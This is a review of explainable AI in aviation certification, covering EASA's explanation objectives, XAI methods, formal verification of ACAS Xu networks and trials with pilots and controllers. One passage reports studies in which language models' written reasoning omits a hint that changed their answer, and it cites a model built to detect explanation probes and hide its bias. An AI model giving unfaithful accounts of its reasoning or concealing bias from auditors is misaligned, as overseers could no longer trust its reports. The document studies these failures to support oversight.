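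> The system recommends airport B, and a decision is needed by 14:30. The aircraft would land there at 14:52 with 2.9 t of fuel; the minimum is 1.2 t. Airport A is 8 minutes closer, but a storm is forecast there from 14:40 to 15:10, and its runway is wet, with 150 m to spare. Airport C has good weather, but the aircraft would land with 1.5 t of fuel. A would rank first only if the storm missed it and its runway were dry. The ranking puts safety margins first, then flying time, and does not consider passenger connections. It is based on the 14:00 airport weather, the 13:00 storm forecast, the 13:50 runway report for A, and fuel data from the aircraft's sensors.

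Now suppose that a controller offers the crew a direct route to B through a gap in the traffic and needs an answer within thirty seconds. A designer might cut the message to one line:

> B. Landing fuel 2.9 t. Not A: wet runway. Not C: low fuel.

| Objective | Twenty minutes | Thirty seconds |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10, need | The crew is choosing an airport and needs reasons for the ranking | The same need |
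| EXP-11, clarity | Likely to be met, subject to tests with crews | Doubtful: "low fuel" could mean less than the minimum or only less than at B |
| EXP-12, relevance | The crew can check each reason and see what would change the ranking | The crew can check the runway but is not told about the storm |
| EXP-13, detail | Suits a crew with time to read | Suits the time available |
| EXP-14, customisation | Applies only if the adviser has such a setting | The same |
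| EXP-15, timing | Arrives well before the decision | Arrives with the recommendation |
| EXP-16, on request | Could offer the full comparison behind each line | Could offer the longer message, but the crew has no time to open it |
| EXP-17, validity | Depends on whether these reasons produced the ranking | The same, and it omits the storm |

Issue 02 is inconsistent about urgent situations. Its text on the level of detail says that users need concise explanations in these situations, but its text on timing says that real-time explanations would not help them. The second statement may suit a system that acts on its own, but it doesn't suit a Level 1B advisory system, because the crew still has to make the decision and would have little to go on besides their own training and the name of the recommended airport.

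### Can anyone measure relevance and validity?

An experiment could test whether explanations are relevant in EASA's sense. Two groups of crews in a simulator could receive the same 40 recommendations, ten of them deliberately poor, but only one group would see explanations. If that group rejected eight of the poor recommendations and the other group rejected four, while both accepted the good ones equally often, the explanations would have helped crews judge the recommendations. Issue 02 sets no pass mark for such a test, so the applicant and EASA would have to agree on one.

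Experts can also judge relevance directly. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which air traffic controllers watched two programs direct simulated traffic and commented aloud. For a selected aircraft, the display circled the other aircraft that each program identified as relevant to its plans. In one case, a program called Hawk identified a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one could catch up with it. The difference in speed was 12 knots, so the gap was shrinking by only one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers said that the slower aircraft "was never really relevant traffic".

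That episode also shows the difficulty with validity. The display identified an aircraft that Hawk's rules had picked out, so the explanation accurately reflected the program. It was also useful, because it exposed excessive caution. If the controllers had graded explanations by whether they agreed with them, they would have marked this one down despite its accuracy.

Objective EXP-17 is a single sentence that does not define validity or suggest a means of compliance. The explanation "A has a wet runway" could therefore count as valid because the runway is wet, or because the wetness lowered A's place in the ranking. An explanation may be valid in one sense but not the other.

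*Explainable AI* (2026) proposes testing explanations against conservation laws and other established knowledge as part of certification. For the diversion adviser, this could mean comparing a stated fuel burn with the aircraft's known performance. The test would catch physically impossible explanations, but a physically sound explanation is not necessarily the actual reason for the model's advice. To find the actual reason, a developer has to alter the model's inputs or examine its workings. This was easier for the controllers' programs, Hawk and Falcon, because Hawk applies rules and Falcon calculates the best combination of plans. Both can display the aircraft that entered the calculation. A trained network usually provides no such list, so the developer has to reconstruct the reasons.

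An applicant could make EXP-17 testable by turning it into a specific claim. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to the accuracy of a simulated copy of UK airspace. It breaks a general claim into narrower ones and states the evidence, assumptions and thresholds for each. A claim for the diversion adviser might be that in 95 per cent of test cases, the first reason displayed is the one that contributed most to the recommendation. The figure is arbitrary, but an authority could dispute it and check whether the system meets it.

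### When a short explanation misleads

The thirty-second message would fail that test. Suppose the adviser gives each airport a score, and B leads A by 7 points. The forecast storm contributes 6 points to this lead and A's wet runway 5, while A's shorter flying time takes away 4:

6 + 5 − 4 = 7

The designer may have chosen to display the runway because a crew can verify it quickly by radio. But if the tower at A reports that its runway is now dry, a crew that has seen only "Not A: wet runway" could reasonably conclude that A is now the better choice. The adviser would still recommend B, which leads by 2 points because of the storm, so the message could mislead the crew even though it was true.

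Adding one word would fix this message. "Not A: storm, wet runway" includes both of the factors that count against A, so the crew would know that a dry runway removes only one of them. Designers could look for such failures by changing one fact at a time and asking crews to predict the new recommendation, first with the short message and then with the long one. If crews predict much worse with the short message, it leaves out something they need.

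Longer explanations can also be harder to take in. Falcon displayed complete plans for all the aircraft it was directing, and the controllers told Procter and colleagues that this was useful but "a lot to interpret". They found Hawk easier to follow, although it showed no plan beyond its next instruction.

The arithmetic above also assumes that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount. In a neural network, the effect of a wet runway may depend on the wind, the aircraft's weight and dozens of other inputs, so even a long list of reasons may be only an approximation. Some models may have no accurate explanation that a crew could read in thirty seconds. The developer could then use a simpler model for the ranking, or restrict the adviser to decisions that leave the crew enough time. EASA also allows explanations after the event, but these cannot help a crew choose where to land.

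## Which explainable-AI methods have been proposed, and are their explanations true to the model?

EASA lets the applicant choose the explanation method, and dozens are available. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) divides them into transparent models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly, and post-hoc techniques, which engineers apply to finished models that are too complex to follow.

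A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it matches what the model did. An explanation can be clear and persuasive without being faithful. For example, a picture that highlights the truck on the runway will look right even if the network reacted to the truck's shadow. EASA's objective EXP-17 concerns the validity of explanations but does not define validity, and faithfulness is the stricter way to read it.

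### Maps of what a camera network responds to

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by its importance to the network's output. One common measure of importance is the gradient |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which is how much the output f would change if pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter. Activation maps show which regions of the image produce the strongest response in the network's inner layers. Most such methods are post-hoc and need no change to the network or its training (*xAI-CV*, 2025), so a developer can add them to a finished product.

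In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until the network could no longer recognise anything, and then redrew the maps. The maps from some methods changed greatly, but those from others, notably guided backpropagation, barely changed and still traced the outlines of objects, as a simple edge detector would. An engineer would learn about the image from such a map, but almost nothing about the network. The test takes little computation and an authority could reasonably ask for it, although a method that passes may still mislead in other ways.

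In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway, then examined how it represents images internally. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as 384 numbers. The researchers broke these representations down into 512 recurring patterns, using at most eight per patch. Their images came from four sources, which included simulators and satellite services. They classed a pattern as "content" if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, as runway edges did, and as "style" if it was concentrated in one or two, as one simulator's textures were.

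They then scored the network's reliance on each pattern by multiplying its weight in the final calculation by its average strength. About 82 per cent of the total fell on content. This is encouraging, but there are reasons for caution:

- The researchers split the patterns at the median, so half of them counted as content whatever the network had learned.
- A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80 per cent even though its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9. The score could not tell the better network from the worse one.
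- A misleading feature that all four sources share would count as content. If every truck in every source were yellow, so would yellow paint.

A more direct test would delete the style patterns and measure how far the predicted corners move.

The patterns could also serve as a warning in flight. By checking for 34 of them, Valentin and colleagues could usually tell images that contained the runway from images that showed none of its corners. Given one random image of each kind, the check would rank the pair correctly 96 per cent of the time. They propose discarding the network's answer when too few of the patterns are present. However, a missing runway is an easy case, and a runway half hidden by fog would be a better test.

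### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Many aviation models use tabular data, such as weather, departure times or engine temperatures. The best-known methods for explaining these models are LIME and SHAP. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of one case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the outputs. The formula approximates the model only near that case.

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For input i, out of a set N of n inputs, the value is

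φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's prediction given only the inputs in S. The formula averages the change in the prediction when input i is added, over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

Suppose a model predicts a flight's delay from whether there is a storm at the destination and whether the aircraft arrived late from its previous flight. It predicts 10 minutes with neither, 16 with the storm alone, 12 with the late aircraft alone, and 22 with both.

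| Order | Change when A joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 16 − 10 = 6 | 22 − 16 = 6 |
| B, then A | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 8 | 4 |

The contributions add up to 12, the full rise from 10 to 22. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the model's output and its average prediction, as *Data-Driven Insights into Jet Turbulence* (2025) states.

This shows an engineer how the model's prediction divides between the two inputs. It does not show that the flight would arrive eight minutes earlier without the storm. Without the storm, the model's own prediction would fall by ten minutes, from 22 to 12. The figures differ because the storm and the late aircraft together add four minutes more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method splits those four minutes equally between them.

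SHAP values are even less reliable as a guide to real causes. If a shortage of ground staff makes aircraft late and also delays their next departure, SHAP values for a model with no staffing data will attribute the departure delay to the late aircraft. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026), which applies SHAP to a similar problem, cautions that the values measure correlation, not causality. Likewise, in a model of component wear, a large contribution from oil temperature doesn't show that cooler oil would make an engine last longer.

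The contributions can also change even if the model stays the same. A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from reference cases. If the reference flights in the example had all involved late aircraft, the starting prediction would be 12 minutes, the storm would contribute 10 minutes and the late aircraft would contribute nothing. Twenty inputs have more than a million possible combinations, so programs often estimate Shapley values from a sample of them, and two runs may give different values.

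Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed in 2018 that tiny changes to an input could substantially alter LIME and SHAP explanations even when the prediction hardly changed. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a deliberately biased model that could detect the artificial inputs these methods create and give unbiased predictions on them, so neither method revealed the bias. An auditor should therefore run the explanation software independently, with several random seeds and reference sets, rather than rely on the applicant's charts.

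Cantero and colleagues describe a study that applied both methods to neural networks for monitoring aircraft health and considered the models' stability and consistency, but they give no figures.

### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different result. One example is the diversion adviser's statement that airport A would rank first "only if the storm missed it and its runway were dry." Keane and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for AI agents in air traffic control because the method doesn't depend on how an agent works internally.

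*SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to engine wear. Its model estimates a turbofan's remaining life from recent sensor readings. A second program searches for small changes to the adjustable readings that would raise the estimate by a chosen percentage. It penalises large changes, abrupt jumps and combinations unlike those in the training data. The table gives the results for simulated engines flown on real flight profiles.

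| Target rise in predicted life | Explanations that reached the target | Explanations judged plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 77% |
| 10% | 92% | 77% |
| 20% | 77% | 92% |
| 30% | 8% | 92% |
| 50% | 0% | 85% |

The method works for modest targets but fails for ambitious ones because, according to Karazian and colleagues, larger gains would need unrealistic changes. On an older set of simulated engines, 73 per cent of explanations reached the 5 per cent target, but only 27 per cent were plausible. The spread of the results implies that the two test sets contained only 13 and 15 engines. The explanations were also less compact than the researchers suggest. At the 5 per cent target, they changed about 72 per cent of the adjustable readings, and a maintenance engineer would have to consider all of these changes.

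Counterfactuals are easy to check against the model, because anyone can enter the changed inputs and see whether the output changes. That makes them faithful in a narrow sense, but a change that lengthens the predicted life may not lengthen the actual life. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) identifies two other problems: one case may have many counterfactuals, each pointing to a different component, and some counterfactuals describe impossible states, such as saving fuel by switching off the engine while keeping the same speed.

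### Surrogates and interpretable models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. Developers often use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. If the two models agree closely enough, people can study the tree in place of the original, as *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) explains. (EASA also uses "surrogate model" for a fast approximation of a physics simulation, which is a different thing.)

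A tree that agrees with a diversion adviser in 97 per cent of cases may still not match it closely enough. The other 3 per cent are likely to be unusual cases that the tree's few questions do not cover, and an investigator would most want to understand those. Developers should therefore report the agreement separately for rare and dangerous situations.

An interpretable model is its own explanation, so the explanation is always true to the model. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in 2019. She argued that an explanation that always matched a complex model would make that model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation, she reasoned, must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users cannot tell which. She also disputed the belief that accuracy requires complexity, at least when the inputs have clear meanings.

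One candidate, the explainable boosting machine, learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it is about as accurate as leading complex models. Because it adds each input's effect separately, in the delay example it would predict 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 minutes for a flight with both problems, while the original model predicts 22. The developer can add a term for the pair, and the model stays readable as long as there are few such terms.

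Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than those people cannot interpret. *Pilot selection in the era of Virtual reality* (2025) compares models that distinguish expert pilots from novices by their eye movements and control inputs. The best model was right 93.3 per cent of the time, but people could not interpret it. An interpretable decision tree using five variables, such as the share of time spent looking at the altitude indicator, was right 88.9 per cent of the time, so it made two-thirds more errors.

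The case for complex models is much stronger for camera systems. Valentin and colleagues note that a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. A short list of readable rules seems unlikely to find the runway's corners from raw pixels. A sensible policy would require developers who work with named quantities to show that an interpretable model is not good enough. Developers of camera systems may need a complex network, and the policy should require them to supply other evidence.

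### Explaining a policy learned by trial and error

Air traffic control lies between these cases. The inputs have clear meanings, but the best action depends on many aircraft and on what happens next. Reinforcement learning can produce a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that handles this well but is hard to explain.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) applies saliency to a very small version of the problem. One simulated aircraft crosses a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles, with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in the middle. At each step, the network estimates the future reward for turning 5 degrees left, turning 5 degrees right or flying straight on, and the aircraft takes the option with the highest estimate. The explanation is the gradient of that estimate with respect to each of the six inputs.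 In the sample flight, the zone's coordinates mattered most when the aircraft passed close to it, and the target mattered most near the end.

This looks like sensible behaviour, but the method has two weaknesses. First, it measures how the inputs affect the expected reward rather than the decision. If moving the zone lowered all three estimates equally, the map would highlight the zone even though the aircraft would still make the same turn. Second, the zone stays in one place in the set-up that Mehmeti and colleagues describe. A network trained only on that position has not had to learn how its estimates should change when the zone moves, so its sensitivity to the coordinates may mean little. The experiment also contains no second aircraft, so it does not yet test conflict resolution.

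*Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation* (2025) ranks aircraft by importance, using real traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea. The ranking comes from a trajectory model's attention scores, the weights it gives to each aircraft when predicting another's path. The display resembles the circled aircraft that controllers saw in Procter and colleagues' study. However, according to the Dutch railway study, attention weights rarely explain why a model made a specific prediction. The trajectory model also only predicts where aircraft will go and doesn't decide how to direct them.

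*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, which is designed to choose from a library of strategies rather than use a learned policy. Human controllers recognise these strategies, such as moving two aircraft into parallel lanes. Before issuing an instruction, the agent simulates up to the next hour of traffic, with variations in wind, slow responses from pilots and a 15-minute loss of radio contact. If the plan creates a new conflict, it tries another strategy. Each instruction can be traced to the strategy and the condition that triggered it.

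Mallard is this clear partly because it relies on fixed GPS routes, which leave it far fewer choices than a controller has in today's airspace. So far, Kent and colleagues report only walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simplified scenarios, which do not show whether Mallard could match a learned policy in heavy traffic.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which suit pilots and controllers better than charts. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Both kinds of text appear to describe how the model reached its answer, so researchers have tested whether these descriptions are accurate.

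Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint at the answer. If a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned it. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. An earlier test of the same kind, which Young cites, found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. A model's size predicted the result less well than its family and training method, so a developer cannot assume that a larger model's explanations will be more faithful.

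The gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters most for a cockpit display, because a crew that sees only the answer may miss the factor that decided it. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, although the answers are also shorter and leave out much else. These percentages are uncertain, because different ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

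Even when a model's written reasoning is complete, it doesn't show which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models 50 times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and counted how often they reached the same final answer. One solution contained two similarly worded remarks about a possible mistake. The first made no difference to the chance of reaching that solution's final answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Other language models that read the solutions had only limited success in identifying the important steps.

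Neither study involved aviation. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models act as the controller for a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay, but they scored the radio messages, not any reasons for them. The models reproduced the form of controllers' speech better than its content, so well-phrased text is poor evidence that the content is right. In one exchange, a model replied "Roger" when it should have ended radar service and handed the pilot over to Hayward.

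Some developers have a language model put another method's explanation into words. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) trains a decision tree to imitate a policy, then bases the text on the tree. The text can then be compared with the tree, but errors can arise both in the tree's imitation of the policy and in the text's description of the tree.

A language model that gives advice on diversions would need the same kind of test that Young used. The developer could change the storm forecast, see whether the recommendation changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention the storm. Until a system passes such tests, its stated reasons are best treated as unverified.

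### Proof instead of explanation: the ACAS Xu networks

Some researchers would put the effort into formal verification rather than explainability. An authority needs to know that a system behaves safely for every input it may receive, and explanations of single outputs cannot establish this. Formal verification sometimes can, because it proves mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a given range.

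The standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, which can also advise turns. Its tables are too large for current avionics. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put even a heavily reduced table at more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early version of the table. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

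One property is, in effect, that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A program called Reluplex tries to prove this by searching for a counterexample. Each neuron either passes a positive number on or turns a negative one into zero. Once the program has fixed which neurons do which, the network becomes a set of linear equations. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex can rule out most of them without trying each one. If no combination allows a counterexample, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

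The researchers wrote ten such properties. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. Tools have since become much faster. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the quickest settled many of the ACAS Xu checks in one to three seconds. Some checks found counterexamples, which show that the network broke the property. An engineer can use these directly because each is a specific situation in which the network gives the wrong output.

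Christensen and colleagues point out that even here, the computing effort this approach needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that proofs of selected properties don't show that a network agrees with the whole table. A correct advisory at one moment does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart. Checks that follow the network and the aircraft together usually cover only a limited time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead compares a network's advice with a set of manoeuvres that earlier work had proved safe for an unlimited time.

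Christensen and colleagues use a simpler method, which they call a safety net. They ran networks on every point of the tables for two simplified, open-source systems and recorded each wrong answer in a small correction table. In the best designs, the networks were right for at least 97 per cent of the points. With the correction table, the combined system always matches the original table at those points, and it uses almost a thousand times less memory for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The guarantee does not cover situations between the points. The real systems' tables are also up to 10,000 times larger, and a perfect copy would reproduce any mistake in the original.

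None of this requires explaining the network, because the table already defines the right answer. For such systems, verification deserves more weight than explanation. A runway camera has no such table, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values instead of five. A tool could prove that slightly brightening a particular image never changes the network's answer for it, but not that the camera detects every vehicle.

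Testing can cover some of what proof cannot, but it requires many cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one case in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent, representative test cases without a failure. Explanations can help the developer choose those cases. If a saliency map suggests that the network relies on yellow paint, the developer knows to test it on grey trucks. Investigators can also use explanations to answer questions about a single output, which they cannot do with a proof or a pass rate. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, supplements these methods with run-time assurance, meaning safeguards that act while the system is operating.

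The table suggests where each method could help meet the objectives in EASA's Issue 02, which remain advisory as of December 2026. The matches are a judgement based on the evidence above and do not come from EASA.

| Method | Audience | Objective it could serve | Check needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency and activation maps | Engineers, investigators | EXP-03, explaining single outputs | Does the map change when the weights are randomised? |
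| Analysis of internal patterns | Engineers, authorities | EXP-02, detecting bias | Does removing a pattern change the output as predicted? |
| LIME and SHAP | Engineers, maintenance analysts | EXP-02, linking inputs to outputs | Do results hold across random seeds and reference cases? |
| Counterfactuals | Engineers, end users with time to read | EXP-12, relevance | Is the changed situation physically possible? |
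| Surrogate tree | Engineers, authorities | EXP-03, explaining the whole model | How well does it agree in rare and dangerous cases? |
| Interpretable model | All audiences | EXP-03 and EXP-17, validity | Is it accurate enough for the task? |
| Display of relevant aircraft and plans | Controllers | EXP-12, relevance | Did those aircraft enter the calculation? |
| Language-model reasons | End users | EXP-11, clarity | Do the reasons mention a factor that changed the answer? |
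| Formal verification | Engineers, authorities | EXP-02, absence of unintended behaviour | Do the stated properties cover the hazards? |

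## Do explanations help pilots and controllers decide better?

An explanation can be true to the model without helping the person who reads it. Researchers have to test whether it helps by showing it to pilots or controllers and observing what they do. Aviation has only a few such trials, most with fewer than 35 people. None of the trials described below compared how similar groups responded to the same wrong advice with and without an explanation. They therefore cannot show that explanations help professionals catch a system's mistakes, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

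### Liking, accepting and rejecting

People may like an explanation, follow advice more often when it comes with one, or reject more of the advice that is wrong. These results are easy to confuse, but only the last shows that explanations support oversight, and only if people don't also reject more good advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside aviation, found that a richer interface led people to follow more of an AI's correct advice but override less of its wrong advice. They followed 77.4 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 67.8 per cent with a plain interface, and overrode 35.4 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8 per cent. Because the advice was right in 75 per cent of trials, the share of trials in which people responded appropriately still rose, from about 62 to 67 per cent. A developer could report that rise as a success, but a similar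 interface could reduce safety in a cockpit, where a single missed error might be catastrophic.

Rejecting advice is not always a sign of good judgement. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors* reports that, in earlier work, controllers rejected 25 per cent of the advice that was a disguised replay of their own past solutions.

### What controllers made of explanations

The largest controller trial comes from MAHALO, a project within SESAR, the EU's research programme for air traffic management. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results for 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. The 32 had 4 to 36 years of experience. A program detected pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close together and suggested a new heading for one of them. Each controller worked through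 18 short runs, which combined three kinds of advice with three amounts of explanation. The advice imitated the controller's own habits, imitated the group's habits, or came from an optimising program that ignored both. The display showed the suggested heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with the diagram and a text giving the intended distance between the aircraft.

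Giving controllers more explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, including agreement with the advice, workload and response time, and the trend was slightly negative. The kind of advice mattered more, though not consistently. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario but least in one Swedish scenario.

Westin and colleagues suggest that the negative trend arose because controllers who were shown the intended distance could compare it with the margin they normally keep. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margins were close to the program's typically left the distance unchanged, while the others typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles. Controllers could evidently use the information in the explanation. But the optimised advice aimed for distances of 6.6 to 10.7 nautical miles, all above the usual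 minimum of 5, so those who changed the distance were adjusting it to their preference, not correcting a dangerous error. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice.

ARTIMATION, another SESAR project, compared giving explanations with giving none. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. The participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied a program's solution to a conflict for up to a minute, and then drew their own. They saw the solution alone, with a heat map that coloured safe paths green and conflicting ones red, or with a storyboard that showed the steps, a less efficient alternative and what to do if they acted late.

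All 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the solution with no explanation. They found it quicker to use, and some complained that the heat map hid information on the radar screen. Participants also reported understanding the program's output better without an explanation than with the storyboard. Their trust did not differ significantly between the displays. These results are mostly about what participants liked. Hurter and colleagues do not report whether the explanations improved the solutions participants drew, and they did not include any deliberately faulty advice.

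A later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025), appears to cover the same 21 people, but compares only the heat map against having no explanation. It reports that the heat map reduced mental workload, as measured from brain activity, and made both experts and students more willing to use the tool. But in the earlier paper's table of average scores, the statement "I would like to use this tool in the future" scored 3.22 out of 5 without an explanation and 2.23 with the heat map. With so few participants, the choice of measure and analysis may account for the difference, and neither paper settles whether the heat map helps.

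ARTIMATION also tried SHAP, LIME and a similar method on predictions of take-off delay. Controllers criticised all three because the factors shown had little operational relevance, according to the review in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025).

### Explanations before and after the work

Results from the third SESAR project, TAPAS, suggest that the need for an explanation depends on when it is given. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues report two three-day simulations with operational staff of the Spanish air traffic service provider, but not how many took part. In one simulation, staff planned the next day's traffic with a tool that explained its measures through a decision tree. In the other, controllers resolved conflicts over Madrid with a tool that listed each conflict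 and ranked possible instructions.

Staff wanted detailed explanations while learning to use the tools but rarely looked at them once they understood the approach. The controllers said they had too little time during a conflict for more information to improve their understanding, and they preferred to see one solution by default. They tended to accept a solution that resolved the conflict, even when they would have chosen a different one. These findings come from questionnaires, discussions and observation. No group worked without the extra information, so the trial did not measure whether explanations affected decisions.

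Cordero, a member of the TAPAS team, told CORDIS, the EU's service for publishing research results, that exhaustive explanations eventually become too complex to add value, and that users then "simply have to trust the underlying logic". This may accurately describe how people work with a proven tool, but it also means that users cannot check the tool when its reasoning is hardest to follow. Their approval should therefore not count as a safeguard in those cases.

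Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary AI adviser and 11 reasons for wanting its advice explained. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, seven for justifying a decision to a supervisor, and six for learning from the system. The controllers wanted explanations less when they already agreed with the advice. Skipping the explanation saves time, but a controller who has made the same mistake as the system will then have no reason to read it. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these needs are among controllers.

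Developers have reached similar conclusions about when to give explanations. Kent and colleagues designed a replay of their traffic agent's decisions for training and review, and they consider its level of detail an unnecessary burden during routine work.

Other European projects add little on whether explanations improve decisions. HAIKU is developing six assistants, including two for the cockpit. By February 2024 it had tested explanations for only one, an assistant for tower controllers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which does not include the results. SafeTeam's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reviews a tool that warns pilots when an approach is likely to become unstable. Pilots in focus groups doubted that they needed it, since they usually recognise such approaches themselves. The review also found that an assistant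 for controllers apparently did not show how uncertain its forecasts were. These criticisms of the designs are useful, but they do not come from comparing decisions made with and without explanations. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that a third project, JARVIS, tested a conflict-resolution assistant with eight controllers. A group that small could reveal only very large effects.

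### When the advice is wrong

In the most informative trial, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to make three diversion decisions in a desktop simulator. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours, and all but two were first officers. In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which was close and had good weather. But Hanover was running out of room, and the system did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there.

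Each pilot used one of four versions of the system, all of which showed the same table of airports with details such as weather, runways and remaining fuel. Two versions recommended airports and used coloured highlights to show which criteria an airport barely met or failed. A third version made no recommendations and used the highlights only as hints, which pilots could also see during normal flight. Zhang and colleagues counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

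| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only, no AI | 1 of 8 |
| Hints from normal flight onward | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations with highlights | 6 of 8 |
| Hints in normal flight, then recommendations with highlights | 3 of 8 |

The pilots with recommendations and highlights were six times as likely to make this mistake as those without AI. But the groups were so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly less likely to 39 times as likely. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.02, but this was one of three comparisons, and a simple correction for that would raise it to 0.06. The differences for the other two versions were not statistically significant.

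The trial doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because nobody received recommendations without highlights. But it shows how an accurate highlight can mislead. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the system marked in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wetness as harmless or did not mention it. Many pilots who saw the red marks also judged the wetness harmless but still found the marks hard to ignore. One looked more closely at Hanover as a result, explaining that red "doesn't look so good". The highlights correctly showed what the system had penalised, so they would have passed a test of faithfulness.

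In two other trials, controllers noticed that a system had gone wrong. In TAPAS, they detected every staged malfunction of the automated conflict tool and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this of well-trained controllers. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the displayed information helped. In the study by Procter and colleagues, controllers also noticed that the program Hawk was too cautious, but they were not controlling any traffic themselves.

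*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review from outside aviation, says people may miss errors because they take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content. In one experiment it describes, people handled incorrect predictions best with the displays they liked and trusted least. If this also holds for pilots, a developer who picks the display crews prefer could pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

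A trial large enough to show whether explanations help would be expensive. Suppose explanations raised the share of pilots who reject a wrong recommendation from 40 to 60 per cent. If each pilot received one wrong recommendation, researchers would need roughly 95 pilots in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. They could use fewer pilots by giving each one several wrong recommendations, but pilots who have caught two errors in an hour will probably be more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary flight.

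### What aviation professionals say they would accept

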